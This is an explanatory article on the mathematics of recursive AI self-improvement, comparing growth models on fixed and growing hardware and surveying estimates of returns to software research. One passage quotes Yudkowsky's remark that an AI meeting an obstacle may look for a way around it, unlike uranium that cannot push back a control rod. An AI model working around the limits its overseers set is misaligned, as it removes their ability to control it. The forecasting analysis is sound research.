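# Recursive self-improvement of AI software on fixed and on growing hardware

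## Intelligence as software times hardware

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system does some or all of the work of building a better AI system, which then takes over that work. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument depends on repetition, in which one AI builds a second, which builds a third, each better at AI research than the last.

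Good's premise alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, though he thought one would follow "unquestionably". Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor manages a further 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better one, but none is ever 22% better than the first. Whether self-improvement levels off like this or becomes an explosion depends on how the size of the gains changes from one round to the next. In each round, an AI finds an improvement and the improved AI takes over the work.

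### The product and what it implies

An AI's abilities come partly from its hardware (H), the stock of computing power available to run AI systems and research experiments, and partly from its software (S), which here covers everything else that makes it capable, such as algorithms, training methods and data. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

intelligence = S × H

The formula appears in *Why AI may not foom*, a post from the early 2010s on the discussion forum LessWrong ("foom" is the forum's slang for a sudden runaway in an AI's abilities). The post starts from what the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If that is right, software improves in proportion to how good it already is, the way money in a bank account grows in proportion to the balance.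 Hardware then sets the interest rate. Double the speed of the machine and it finds upgrades twice as fast. Double the number of machines instead and the effect is the same, provided the search for upgrades divides perfectly among them. Put together, this gives

dS/dt = c × H × S

where dS/dt is the rate at which software improves and the constant c stands for how easy improvements are to find. The right-hand side is just c times intelligence. If H stays fixed, software grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 0.69 / (c × H). A machine with four times the hardware is therefore four times as intelligent from the start, and it also doubles its software in a quarter of the time.

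Because the factors multiply, the absolute gain from improving one depends on the size of the other. Raising S from 1 to 2 adds 1 unit of intelligence on a machine with H = 1 and 1,000 units on a machine with H = 1,000, but it doubles intelligence on both. The percentage gain is the same on any machine, which is why people who model self-improvement measure gains in percentages. Percentages are also easy to combine. If software improves by 10% and hardware grows by 10%, intelligence rises by 21%, since 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. When growth is continuous, the growth rate of intelligence is the sum of the growth rates of S and H.

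Commenters under the post objected to the hardware factor in the formula. One wrote that speeding up a chicken's brain by a factor of 10,000 would not produce a superhuman intelligence. Another cited the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. In the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of cities, so doubling the hardware lets a machine handle perhaps 1,001 cities in the time it used to need for 1,000. Someone replied that twice the hardware still solves the same problem in half the time. That is true, but it only shows that more hardware allows more thinking. The formula makes the stronger claim that twice the thinking amounts to twice the intelligence.

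The modern form of the idea keeps only the weaker claim. It treats S × H as a quantity of computing power, called *effective compute*, which is the amount that would give the same result with the old software. If a new training method reaches the old performance with a third of the computation, S has tripled, and a developer with 10,000 chips has the effective compute of 30,000. This definition does not involve intelligence. Ord describes a similar step in recent growth models, which start from an AI that can already do research as well as a human. The total amount of AI labour is then the computing power devoted to research times the AI's computational efficiency, since an AI that needs half the computation can run in twice as many copies. He adds that these models describe an explosion in efficiency, or labour, and that nobody has yet modelled an *intelligence* explosion this way. He does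 think the model gives something of a lower bound, because an AI could also put research effort into becoming more intelligent, and the best path presumably includes gains in both efficiency and intelligence.

### Fixed hardware and growing hardware

For a developer, fixed hardware means the chips it has this year. These chips limit how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments those researchers can do, and better software is the only way to get more from the same chips. Growing hardware means the chips the developer will have later, whether they are on order, waiting for a data centre to be finished, or still being designed.

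Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have often asked whether AI could build better chips fast enough. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the possibility that AI could become dramatically more capable on existing hardware, through better network architectures, training methods and data. A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration in these software improvements without growth in hardware or human labour.

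No large developer's hardware is fixed, but Ord says a modeller can treat compute as constant if it grows much more slowly than the self-reinforcing growth in efficiency. When the two speeds are closer, hardware growth matters a good deal. Suppose that, in the equation above, software would double every year on the original machines. With fixed hardware, software reaches 2, 4 and 8 times its starting level after one, two and three years. If hardware also doubles smoothly every year, software reaches about 2.7, 20 and 1,100 times its starting level. Both sets of figures are too high because they are calculated as if improvements never got harder to find.

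Hardware may grow independently of the AI, or it may grow because the AI designs it or pays for it. The LessWrong post already describes an example of the second case, in which an AI devotes half its mind to its own software and the other half to making money for more hardware.

### From a finite limit to a singularity

Growth can go in five ways that are worth keeping apart. The numbers below are invented, and every series starts at 1.

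| Pattern | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite limit | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Unbounded but slowing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Steady exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Faster than exponential | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Finite-time singularity | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | no value |

The series with a finite limit approaches 3 but never passes it. The slowing series adds the same amount each year, so its percentage gains fall (100%, 50%, 33%), but it eventually passes any level. Exponential growth keeps the percentage constant. In the faster-than-exponential row, the yearly multiplier doubles each year, from 2 to 4 to 8, but the series still has a finite value at every date. The singularity, by contrast, follows the formula 5 / (5 − t), where t is the time in years. It passes every finite number before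 year 5, when the formula becomes undefined.

After three years, the series heading for a singularity is the lowest in the table, below even the one that will never pass 3. Early figures are a poor guide to the eventual outcome. Ord proves more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the underlying equation, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out that growth is heading for a singularity. He would still count them as limited evidence.

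Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity on a particular date. A singularity in a model means that the model must stop applying at some point before that date. The model may be good up to that point, and if the real limit is many orders of magnitude away, it could describe most of the growth.

Much of the literature recognises only four of the five patterns, because of the equation it uses. Economists usually write the growth of some level A as dA/dt = c × A^p and let the exponent p do the work. Growth is linear for p = 0, quadratic for p = ½ and exponential for p = 1, and for any p above 1 it ends in a singularity. No value of p gives growth that is faster than exponential and yet free of a singularity. (None gives a finite limit either. Modellers who want a ceiling have to add a term for it.) Ord shows that the missing pattern appears as soon as one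 allows other equations. His test is to add up waiting times. If A grows at rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA / f(A), so the whole climb from today's level A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

and there is a singularity exactly when this total is finite. For f(A) = A² the total is 1/A₀, so the end comes on a fixed date. For f(A) = A × log A it is infinite, although A grows as an exponential of an exponential. The gap between exponential and singular growth looks narrow here, but it becomes much wider once a model includes generation time, the time each round takes.

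Which row a real AI falls in depends mostly on how quickly improvements get harder to find. The LessWrong post sorts the possible improvements by value for effort, best first, and groups them into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software. Finishing a tier makes the AI twice as capable, so if the next tier takes twice the intellectual work, the AI finishes it in the same time as the last one, and growth is exponential. Growth is slower than exponential if the work more than doubles from tier to tier, and faster if it less than doubles. Economists now estimate much the same thing, which they call returns to software research.

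### Intelligence has no agreed unit

Every number in the table assumes a scale. One commenter on the LessWrong post complained that even naive dimensional analysis showed that its equations were meaningless. That is harsh, but it is fair to ask what one unit of software quality would be.

Ord separates two difficulties in measuring intelligence. The familiar one is that researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Many of them use benchmarks, which measure the fraction of a set of tasks that a system can solve. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is instead the ability to *learn* a wide variety of skills efficiently, which makes it a matter of capability per unit of input. The less familiar difficulty is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not show how far apart they are. In chess, for example,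 Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, it is correct to call its improvement linear in Elo, and also correct to call it exponential in strength, since its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year.

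The choice of scale for measuring software can determine whether take-off looks slow, and its effect is easy to overlook. To show that take-off could be slow, the LessWrong post describes an AI that in 2080 equals all the world's AI researchers combined. The post measures software in years of research done since 2000, so the AI starts at 80 and adds 1 a year. That is initial growth of 1.25%, for a doubling time of about 55 years (the post gives 58). But if software is measured by its efficiency, and human researchers had been doubling that efficiency every year, the same AI working at their pace starts with a doubling time of one year.

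A common objection to the product model has a similar weakness. Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that exponential improvements in hardware bring only linear gains in performance, according to a forum *Summary* of David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If the performance scale is like Elo, this finding is compatible with steady percentage gains on another, equally natural scale. The objection is stronger when people care about the linear scale itself, as they might with the size of problem a machine can handle.

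Logarithms also turn the product into a sum, since log(S × H) = log S + log H. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling of software adds a fixed amount, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. Some of the distinctions in the table disappear on this scale. In base 2, the exponential row becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The faster-than-exponential row becomes 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, whose percentage gains shrink, so it now belongs with the slowing kind.

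The singularity remains on the same logarithmic scale. The last row of the table has reached only 2.3 at year 4, and about 12.3 when nine hours remain, but it still passes every finite level before year 5. If a quantity outgrows all bounds by some date, its logarithm does too. Ord generalizes this by calling two measures "similar" when unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other. A singularity on one measure is then a singularity on every similar measure. A finite limit also remains on the logarithmic scale, since the logarithm of a quantity that never passes 3 never passes log 3. A change of scale can turn the three patterns in between into one another, so a claim that AI progress is "exponential" or "super-exponential" means little until one knows the measure.

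Ord's result has an exception for measures that have a ceiling. One example is the average number of tasks an AI completes between failures. An AI that fails once in 10 tasks gets 90% right, and one that fails once in 1,000 gets 99.9% right. If the average run between failures goes to infinity on some date, the percentage reaches 100 on that date, which is not paradoxical. Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a physics term for a singularity that comes from the way of measuring. Physicists took decades to establish that the singularity in Schwarzschild's 1916 equations at the edge of a black hole was of this kind, while the one at the centre was not. Ord suspects the same of an infinity in the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on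 the kinds of task in the benchmark, but the model might still lack creativity or be slow to learn from few examples.

He suspects that effective compute could behave the same way. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. In fields without such checks, an AI's performance might level off no matter how much computation it had. Effective compute gives the product S × H a proper unit, but the product then measures something narrower than Good had in mind. An AI could complete a singularity in effective compute and still be worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

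## Adding up percentage gains on fixed hardware

When hardware is fixed, a percentage gain in software is an equal percentage gain in intelligence. An AI that makes its software 10% better becomes a 10% better AI researcher, and the strength of the feedback depends on how much further improvement that extra 10% brings. Some modellers count separate rounds of improvement, and others treat research as continuous. In both kinds of model, progress accelerates if the feedback is strong. If it is weak, intelligence has a ceiling in the models that count rounds but keeps growing slowly forever in the continuous ones.

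### Gains with a finite sum

Suppose software improves by a fraction g₁ in round 1, g₂ in round 2, and so on. After n rounds it stands at

S₀ × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ)

where S₀ is its starting level. As long as no gain is negative, this product has a ceiling exactly when the sum g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … is finite. To see why, multiply out the brackets. The result contains 1, every one of the gains, and many positive cross terms, so the product is at least 1 plus the sum. It is also at most e raised to the power of the sum, because 1 + g is never more than e^g. A finite sum therefore puts a ceiling on software, and an infinite sum rules one out.

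The table follows three series of gains that all start at 10%. The entries give the level of software, starting from 1.

| Gain in round n | After 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths of the last gain | 1.10 | 1.88 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 10% / n² | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 10% / n | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.10 | 4.18 | none |

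If each gain is nine tenths of the last (10%, 9%, 8.1%), the gains add up to 100%. They compound, so software doubles in round 12 and then levels off at about 2.65 times its starting level, short of a second doubling. Gains of 10%/n² in round n (10%, 2.5%, 1.1%) add up to only 16.4%, and nearly all of the improvement comes in the first few rounds. Gains of 10%/n (10%, 5%, 3.3%) have no finite sum, so software eventually passes every level. But the first doubling takes about 620 rounds, and the second isn't complete until about round 640,000. After 10,000 rounds, software is still behind where the first series would have taken it.

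Gains can even shrink a little faster than 1/n and still have an infinite sum. Ord gives the example of 1/(n log n), though the sum becomes finite if the logarithm is raised to any power above 1. If round n brought a gain of 10%/(n log n), software would have no ceiling, but doubling once would take more rounds than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### The multiplication factor k

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, borrowed the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics to describe how one gain leads to the next. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For an AI, k is the percentage gain in software that a 1% gain in intelligence produces in the next round. On fixed hardware, each gain is k times the last.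 If k stays constant and below 1, the gains add up to g₁/(1 − k), where g₁ is the first gain, so software has a ceiling.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile produced an average of k neutrons in the next generation and k² in the one after that. While k was below 1, these generations added up to 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including the first, so a steady trickle of stray neutrons produced a steady count. Each time someone pulled a neutron-absorbing rod a little further out of the pile, k rose and the count climbed, then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would not level off. k was now 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until the shutdown 28 minutes later.

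In this comparison, the neutron count corresponds to the size of the current percentage gain, not the level of software. A pile with k = 1 runs at a steady power, whereas an AI with k = 1 gets the same percentage gain every round, so its software grows exponentially. When k is above 1, the percentage gains increase each round. With k = 1.1 and a first gain of 10%, every round from the 26th onwards more than doubles the software level.

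Yudkowsky describes three scenarios. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 because performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that does work w gets a return of log(w). If it adds that return to the original work, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. For w = 100 the returns are 4.605, 4.650 and 4.651, so the process has almost stopped after two reinvestments. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI raises economic growth gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1.

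Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy. He notes that an AI that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it, whereas uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out of the pile. He therefore thinks the problem has more in common with the economics of investment than with physics.

The case for k above 1 is based largely on human intelligence. Chalmers thought that a 10% increase in design ability would probably produce a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. His example was Alan Turing, who was not enormously more capable than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Yudkowsky argued that improvements in the brain do not seem to have become drastically harder for evolution to find, since it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

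Neither argument transfers easily to software on a fixed machine. Turing's case compares two individuals and doesn't show the average return on a 10% gain. On evolution, *Why AI may not foom* objects that natural selection could also improve the hardware, including the brain's size, the density of its neurons and the number of connections between them. If these factors multiply, improving one makes improving another more valuable. Returns could then have accelerated in a way that isn't possible for an AI that can change only its software.

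Whether k is just above or just below 1 also matters less than one might expect. Suppose again that the first gain is 10%. The ceiling is 1.2 times the starting level for k = 0.5, 2.65 times for k = 0.9, about 17,000 times for k = 0.99, and around 10⁷⁰ times for k = 0.9994. Over 100 rounds, an AI would improve about 11,000-fold with k = 0.9994 and 18,000-fold with k = 1.0006. Yudkowsky once wrote that there was "one hell of a big difference" between these two values of k, which is true in a nuclear pile, where neutrons can go through a great many generations in a minute.

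A k below 1 in every round also doesn't guarantee a ceiling. In the 10%/n series, the ratio of each gain to the one before is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. In the 10%/n² series, it is 1/4, then 4/9, then 9/16. Both ratios stay below 1 and approach it, but only the 10%/n² series has a ceiling. A ceiling is guaranteed if k stays below some fixed number less than 1, but no finite run of measurements can show that it will.

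*Why AI may not foom* raises two objections to the nuclear comparison. The first is that the comparison reveals little about how long a round of self-improvement takes. The second is that minds don't solve problems through a burst of insights that either dies out or multiplies. People who have no immediate insight keep thinking, and an AI could presumably still make progress by using a slower, more exhaustive "fallback" search.

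### Research as a continuous process

The usual equation for continuous research comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe how human researchers improve technology. In the AI version, research effort is S × H, because better software and more hardware both increase the amount of AI labour. Software then improves at the rate

dS/dt = δ × (S × H)^λ × S^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for the productivity of research. The duplication parameter λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52% faster. The difficulty parameter β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would improve software by the same percentage every year. With β = 0.5, that percentage halves each time software becomes four times as good.

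Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

g = δ × H^λ × S^(λ−β)

Better software adds research labour, which raises the growth rate through λ, and uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the rate through β. Fixed hardware contributes only a constant. A developer with more chips therefore grows faster from the start, but the number of chips does not affect whether growth then speeds up or slows down. Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

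Now set S to 1 at the moment when AI takes over the research, and let g₀ be the growth rate at that moment. If λ and β differ, the solution is

S(t) = [1 − (λ − β) × g₀ × t]^(−1/(λ−β))

- If r is below 1, the bracket grows with time, and S eventually grows like t^(1/(β−λ)). The growth rate falls towards zero, but S has no ceiling.
- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate never changes, and S = e^(g₀t).
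- If r is above 1, the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at time 1/((λ − β) × g₀), when S becomes infinite.

For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. If software also starts out growing at one doubling a year (g₀ = 0.69), the singularity comes after 1/(0.1 × 0.69), or about 14.4 years. The table compares this case with steady exponential growth and with the case where λ and β are swapped.

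| Year | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 (r ≈ 0.83) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 32 | 70 |
| 10 | 194 | 1,024 | 135,000 |
| 14 | 882 | 16,384 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 15 | 1,246 | 32,768 | no value |

In the r = 1.2 column, software improves about a thousandfold each time half the remaining period passes. It reaches 1,000 times its starting level after 7.2 years, a million times after 10.8 and a billion times after 12.6. Each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, a barely noticeable difference.

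The date of the singularity depends on the difference between λ and β, but r is only their ratio. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but the singularity is 29 years away. We can therefore use a measurement of r to tell which of the three cases applies, but not how soon a singularity would happen.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that software that starts growing at a rate of one doubling in some period doubles sooner than that, because growth speeds up along the way. In the r = 1.2 example, the first doubling takes 11.6 months. If it took a full year, the singularity would come after 14.9 years. The discrepancy is larger when λ and β are further apart. In their illustration where λ and β differ by 0.39, the singularity comes after 16.65 months if software starts at a rate of one doubling per 4.5 months, and after 19 months if the first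 doubling takes 4.5 months.

Papers use different letters for these quantities. Ord writes r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in the example, while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls that exponent γ and uses r for λ/β. The exponent and λ/β both pass 1 when λ passes β, so the papers agree on where acceleration begins.

### Returns per doubling of research

Integrating the equation shows that S^β rises in proportion to cumulative research, discounted for duplication. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this form to explain the threshold at r = 1. Once the initial level no longer matters much, 1% more cumulative research changes the growth rate by (r − 1)%. This raises the growth rate by 0.2% if r = 1.2 and lowers it by 0.2% if r = 0.8.

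Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), r equals λ/β. If they do, the two definitions agree when research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, which has been roughly true of human research on AI. They differ if effort stays constant, because a constant team's losses from duplication don't grow.

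*Why AI may not foom* gives another version of the same condition, using tiers of difficulty that each double the quality of the software. If each tier takes d times as much work as the one before, it takes d/2 times as long. Without duplication, d is 2^(1/r), so the borderline of d = 2, where growth is exponential, is the same as r = 1.

Forethought gives two numerical examples. In both, each researcher produces one paper a month, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that fit on the hardware. If the first doubling requires 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, which corresponds to an r of about 0.63. If they require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months. Here r is about 1.7. Improvements get harder to find in both examples, so diminishing returns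 alone do not rule out an explosion.

Tiers also make it easier to see that r need not be constant, since the tenth tier may not relate to the ninth as the ninth did to the eighth. *Why AI may not foom* compares not knowing what a tier contains to not knowing whether a task has an efficient algorithm. A single discovery could also be worth several tiers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that acceleration at one time does not imply permanent acceleration, though they would consider even a temporary episode notable.

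Real improvements also arrive one at a time, not continuously as in the smooth equation. Li and colleagues studied a version in which improvements come at random moments, more often as software gets better, and each improves the software by some percentage. They proved that, whatever the distribution of the percentages, a singularity is certain if r is above 1 and impossible if r is 1 or less.

The size of the improvements affects the date. In the illustration with a smooth singularity at 16.65 months, improvements of 1% each put the date between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each improvement makes software ten times as good, the range is 6.9 to 57 months.

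### Why slow research need not stop

Authors use the word "fizzle" for two different outcomes. Yudkowsky uses it for k below 1, where improvement reaches a ceiling. Forethought uses it for r below 1, and Cunningham and colleagues similarly describe growth below the threshold as "fizzling out". In the continuous equation, growth below the threshold only slows down, and it can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each further doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and Forethought calculates that software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

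The outcomes differ because research depends on different things in the two models. In the model with a constant k, each gain is a fixed multiple of the last one, so a round that produced nothing would be followed by another that produced nothing, however intelligent the AI already was. In the continuous equation, the rate of progress depends on the AI's whole level of intelligence. An AI that found nothing last month is still as capable as before and keeps searching at full strength, as in the fallback search.

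When r is below 1, the growth rate at time t is g₀/(1 + (β − λ) × g₀ × t), which is eventually close to 1/((β − λ) × t). The gains in successive years therefore shrink like 1/n, as they do in the 10%/n series, and their sum is infinite. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, software still grows at a rate of 8.7% a year after a century. The ratio of each year's gain to the previous year's is always below 1 but approaches 1 over time.

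A recent measure makes the connection between k and r clearer. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a "recursive reproduction number" as

R = χ × a / σ

where a is how strongly a gain in capability raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect which survives the process of building the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Capability is on a logarithmic scale. In the continuous equation above, the feedback χ × a is λ and the hardening σ is β, so R is simply r.

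Like k, this number has a threshold at 1, but it describes what happens to an extra gain on top of existing progress. Suppose an AI gets a one-off 10% improvement at the start. If r is 1, the AI stays 10% ahead of where it would have been. In the r ≈ 0.83 example, the lead shrinks to 4.9% after 14.4 years, although software is by then about a thousand times better. In the r = 1.2 example, the lead grows to 37% after ten years, and the singularity comes 50 days sooner. An R below 1 thus means that the benefit of an extra gain fades, but progress can continue.

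Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Generous funding and many human researchers can produce rapid growth below the threshold, and an AI that has just crossed it may accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice.

Measuring a single company could also mislead, because companies learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4% for every 1% the other improves. Neither is above 1 by itself, but if both improve by 1%, each gains a further 1.1%, so the pair is above the threshold.

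The continuous equation seems the more realistic model of an AI laboratory, since AI researchers would keep working whether or not last month went well. Its prediction of unlimited growth is less trustworthy, since Ord regards the missing ceiling as a by-product of the simple power law. Software on a fixed machine may or may not have a ceiling, but even without one, growth can become too slow to matter. If β exceeds λ by 10, software grows as the tenth root of time, and each doubling multiplies the elapsed time by about a thousand.

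### Fixed amounts and percentages

A still simpler model seems to make an intelligence explosion very unlikely. Let R now stand for all the research done so far. Research accumulates at a rate equal to the AI's intelligence I, and intelligence is some power of the accumulated research:

dR/dt = I, with I = R^α

Doubling accumulated research doubles intelligence α times, so α is the same as r when there is no duplication. For any α below 1, intelligence grows like t^(α/(1−α)), which is linear for α = 1/2, quadratic for α = 2/3, and the ninth power of time for α = 0.9. If intelligence is only the logarithm of accumulated research, it reaches about 16.6 after a million units of time. Growth is exponential only if α is 1, when every unit of research adds the same amount to intelligence.

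Self-improvement could be exponential even if AI research has diminishing returns. Research usually gets harder as a field matures, and AI research would not have to be an exception.

The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on what counts as a diminishing return. With α = 1, each unit of research adds the same amount to intelligence, which is a smaller and smaller percentage gain. The unit that takes intelligence from 1 to 2 improves it by 100%, and the unit that takes it from 100 to 101 improves it by 1%.

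Software improvements usually come as percentages. A trick that removes a tenth of the computation from a training run can often do the same for a run that is already a hundred times more efficient. If every unit of research improved intelligence by about 10%, intelligence would be e^(0.1R), and an AI that did its own research would reach a singularity after 10 units of time. A wide range of returns is possible between this case and the logarithmic one, and there is no particular reason to treat α = 1 as the upper limit.

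Forethought argues for the power law as follows. Each idea improves software by some percentage, so a constant stream of ideas would make software grow exponentially. But researchers find the easier ideas first, so keeping the stream constant takes a growing amount of work. There is no reason why software and the work needed to improve it should grow at the same rate, so one doubling of research might bring half a doubling of software or several doublings.

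Evidence from other technologies gives the assumed relationship some indirect support. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and this pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. But the evidence mostly concerns manufacturing experience, not research. Forethought admits that the assumed relationship is one of the more likely sources of an error that would overturn the whole analysis.

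The philosopher Nick Bostrom faced the same issue in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a quantity he called recalcitrance, the amount of work it takes to raise a system's intelligence by one unit. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Hoffman considers an AI that does all the work itself. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. If it falls as intelligence rises, so that each *doubling* takes the same amount of work, there is a singularity.

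In Bostrom's scenario for the last case, a team of fixed size and budget doubles the capability of its system at regular intervals, and then the system takes over the team's job. His example of steady doubling was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But as Hoffman points out, chipmakers appear to have needed ever more resources to sustain the doublings, so the example does not show that a fixed team could have done it. The same problem affects any estimate of r from the history of AI software, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power also grew.

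## Measured returns to software research

On fixed hardware, progress speeds up only if r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is above 1. Nobody has yet observed an AI doing all of its own research, so researchers estimate r from human research and assume that AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns. They compare how fast software improved over some period with how fast the effort behind it grew. Most central estimates for AI lie between 1 and 2, but most ranges around them also include values below 1.

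### The ratio of two growth rates

Let E stand for research effort at a given time. In the continuous equation, the growth rate of software is proportional to E^λ / S^β. Now suppose that software and effort have both been growing exponentially, at rates g_S and g_E. The growth rate of software can stay constant only if E^λ and S^β grow equally fast, so λ × g_E = β × g_S, and

r = λ/β = g_S / g_E

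The returns are the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the input. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so either can be used as the input.

Forethought applies this to algorithms in general, most of them outside AI. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Forethought measures effort by the number of people in the field. Between 1970 and 2014, programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold, or roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. The formula requires continuous growth rates, which lower the result to 3.6. Using only jobs gives 4.4, and using only bachelor's degrees gives 3.4. Forethought warns against trusting this estimate much, because few programmers or graduates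 work on better algorithms.

The ratio also assumes steady growth, which real software often lacks. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) examines the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. Stockfish's efficiency rose gradually, with small fluctuations, until 2020, when the addition of a neural network made it jump. A ratio calculated from data that start just before the jump will be much higher than one from data that start just after it. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the growth equation with statistical models that allow for random fluctuations and jumps. Where data were scarce, they used Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions about λ and β.

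They also offer a rule for choosing the scale. The equation suits a measure of software if exponential growth in effort eventually produces exponential growth in that measure. The rule can help researchers decide, for example, whether to use a chess program's Elo rating or its underlying strength.

### Estimates for AI research

Forethought gives the most weight to computer vision. From 2012 to 2022, the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months. When effort is measured by the number of researchers, Erdil and colleagues' method gives a median r of 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. By the simple ratio, an r of 1.4 would mean effort doubled every 12.6 months.

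Forethought also reports central estimates for four other kinds of software:

- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimization
- 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs
- 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems

Forethought then adjusts these figures by judgement. Gains from better training algorithms multiply with gains from improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and tools, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures don't capture, might double it again. Forethought's best guess is therefore 1 to 4. It lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, because developers would no longer have a growing supply of computing power for experiments.

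Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later made new estimates of the returns to software research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central values of these estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, and its 90% interval, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one of the three that lies entirely above 1. The other two intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. Ho and Whitfill measured effort from publications in each field and fitted the growth equation with Bayesian methods. Because they had only average rates of software progress, they had to assume that progress was steady.

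Ho and Whitfill's second method uses data from a single company, OpenAI. From late 2022, its spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year (a factor of 3.7) and its staff at about 0.85 (a factor of 2.3). Ho and Whitfill guessed that computing power made up about two thirds of research input, which gives input growth of 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency for language models grew at about 1.1, a threefold improvement each year. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is 0.96, just below the threshold. It would be lower still for a fixed stock of chips, since AI labour could replace only part of the input.

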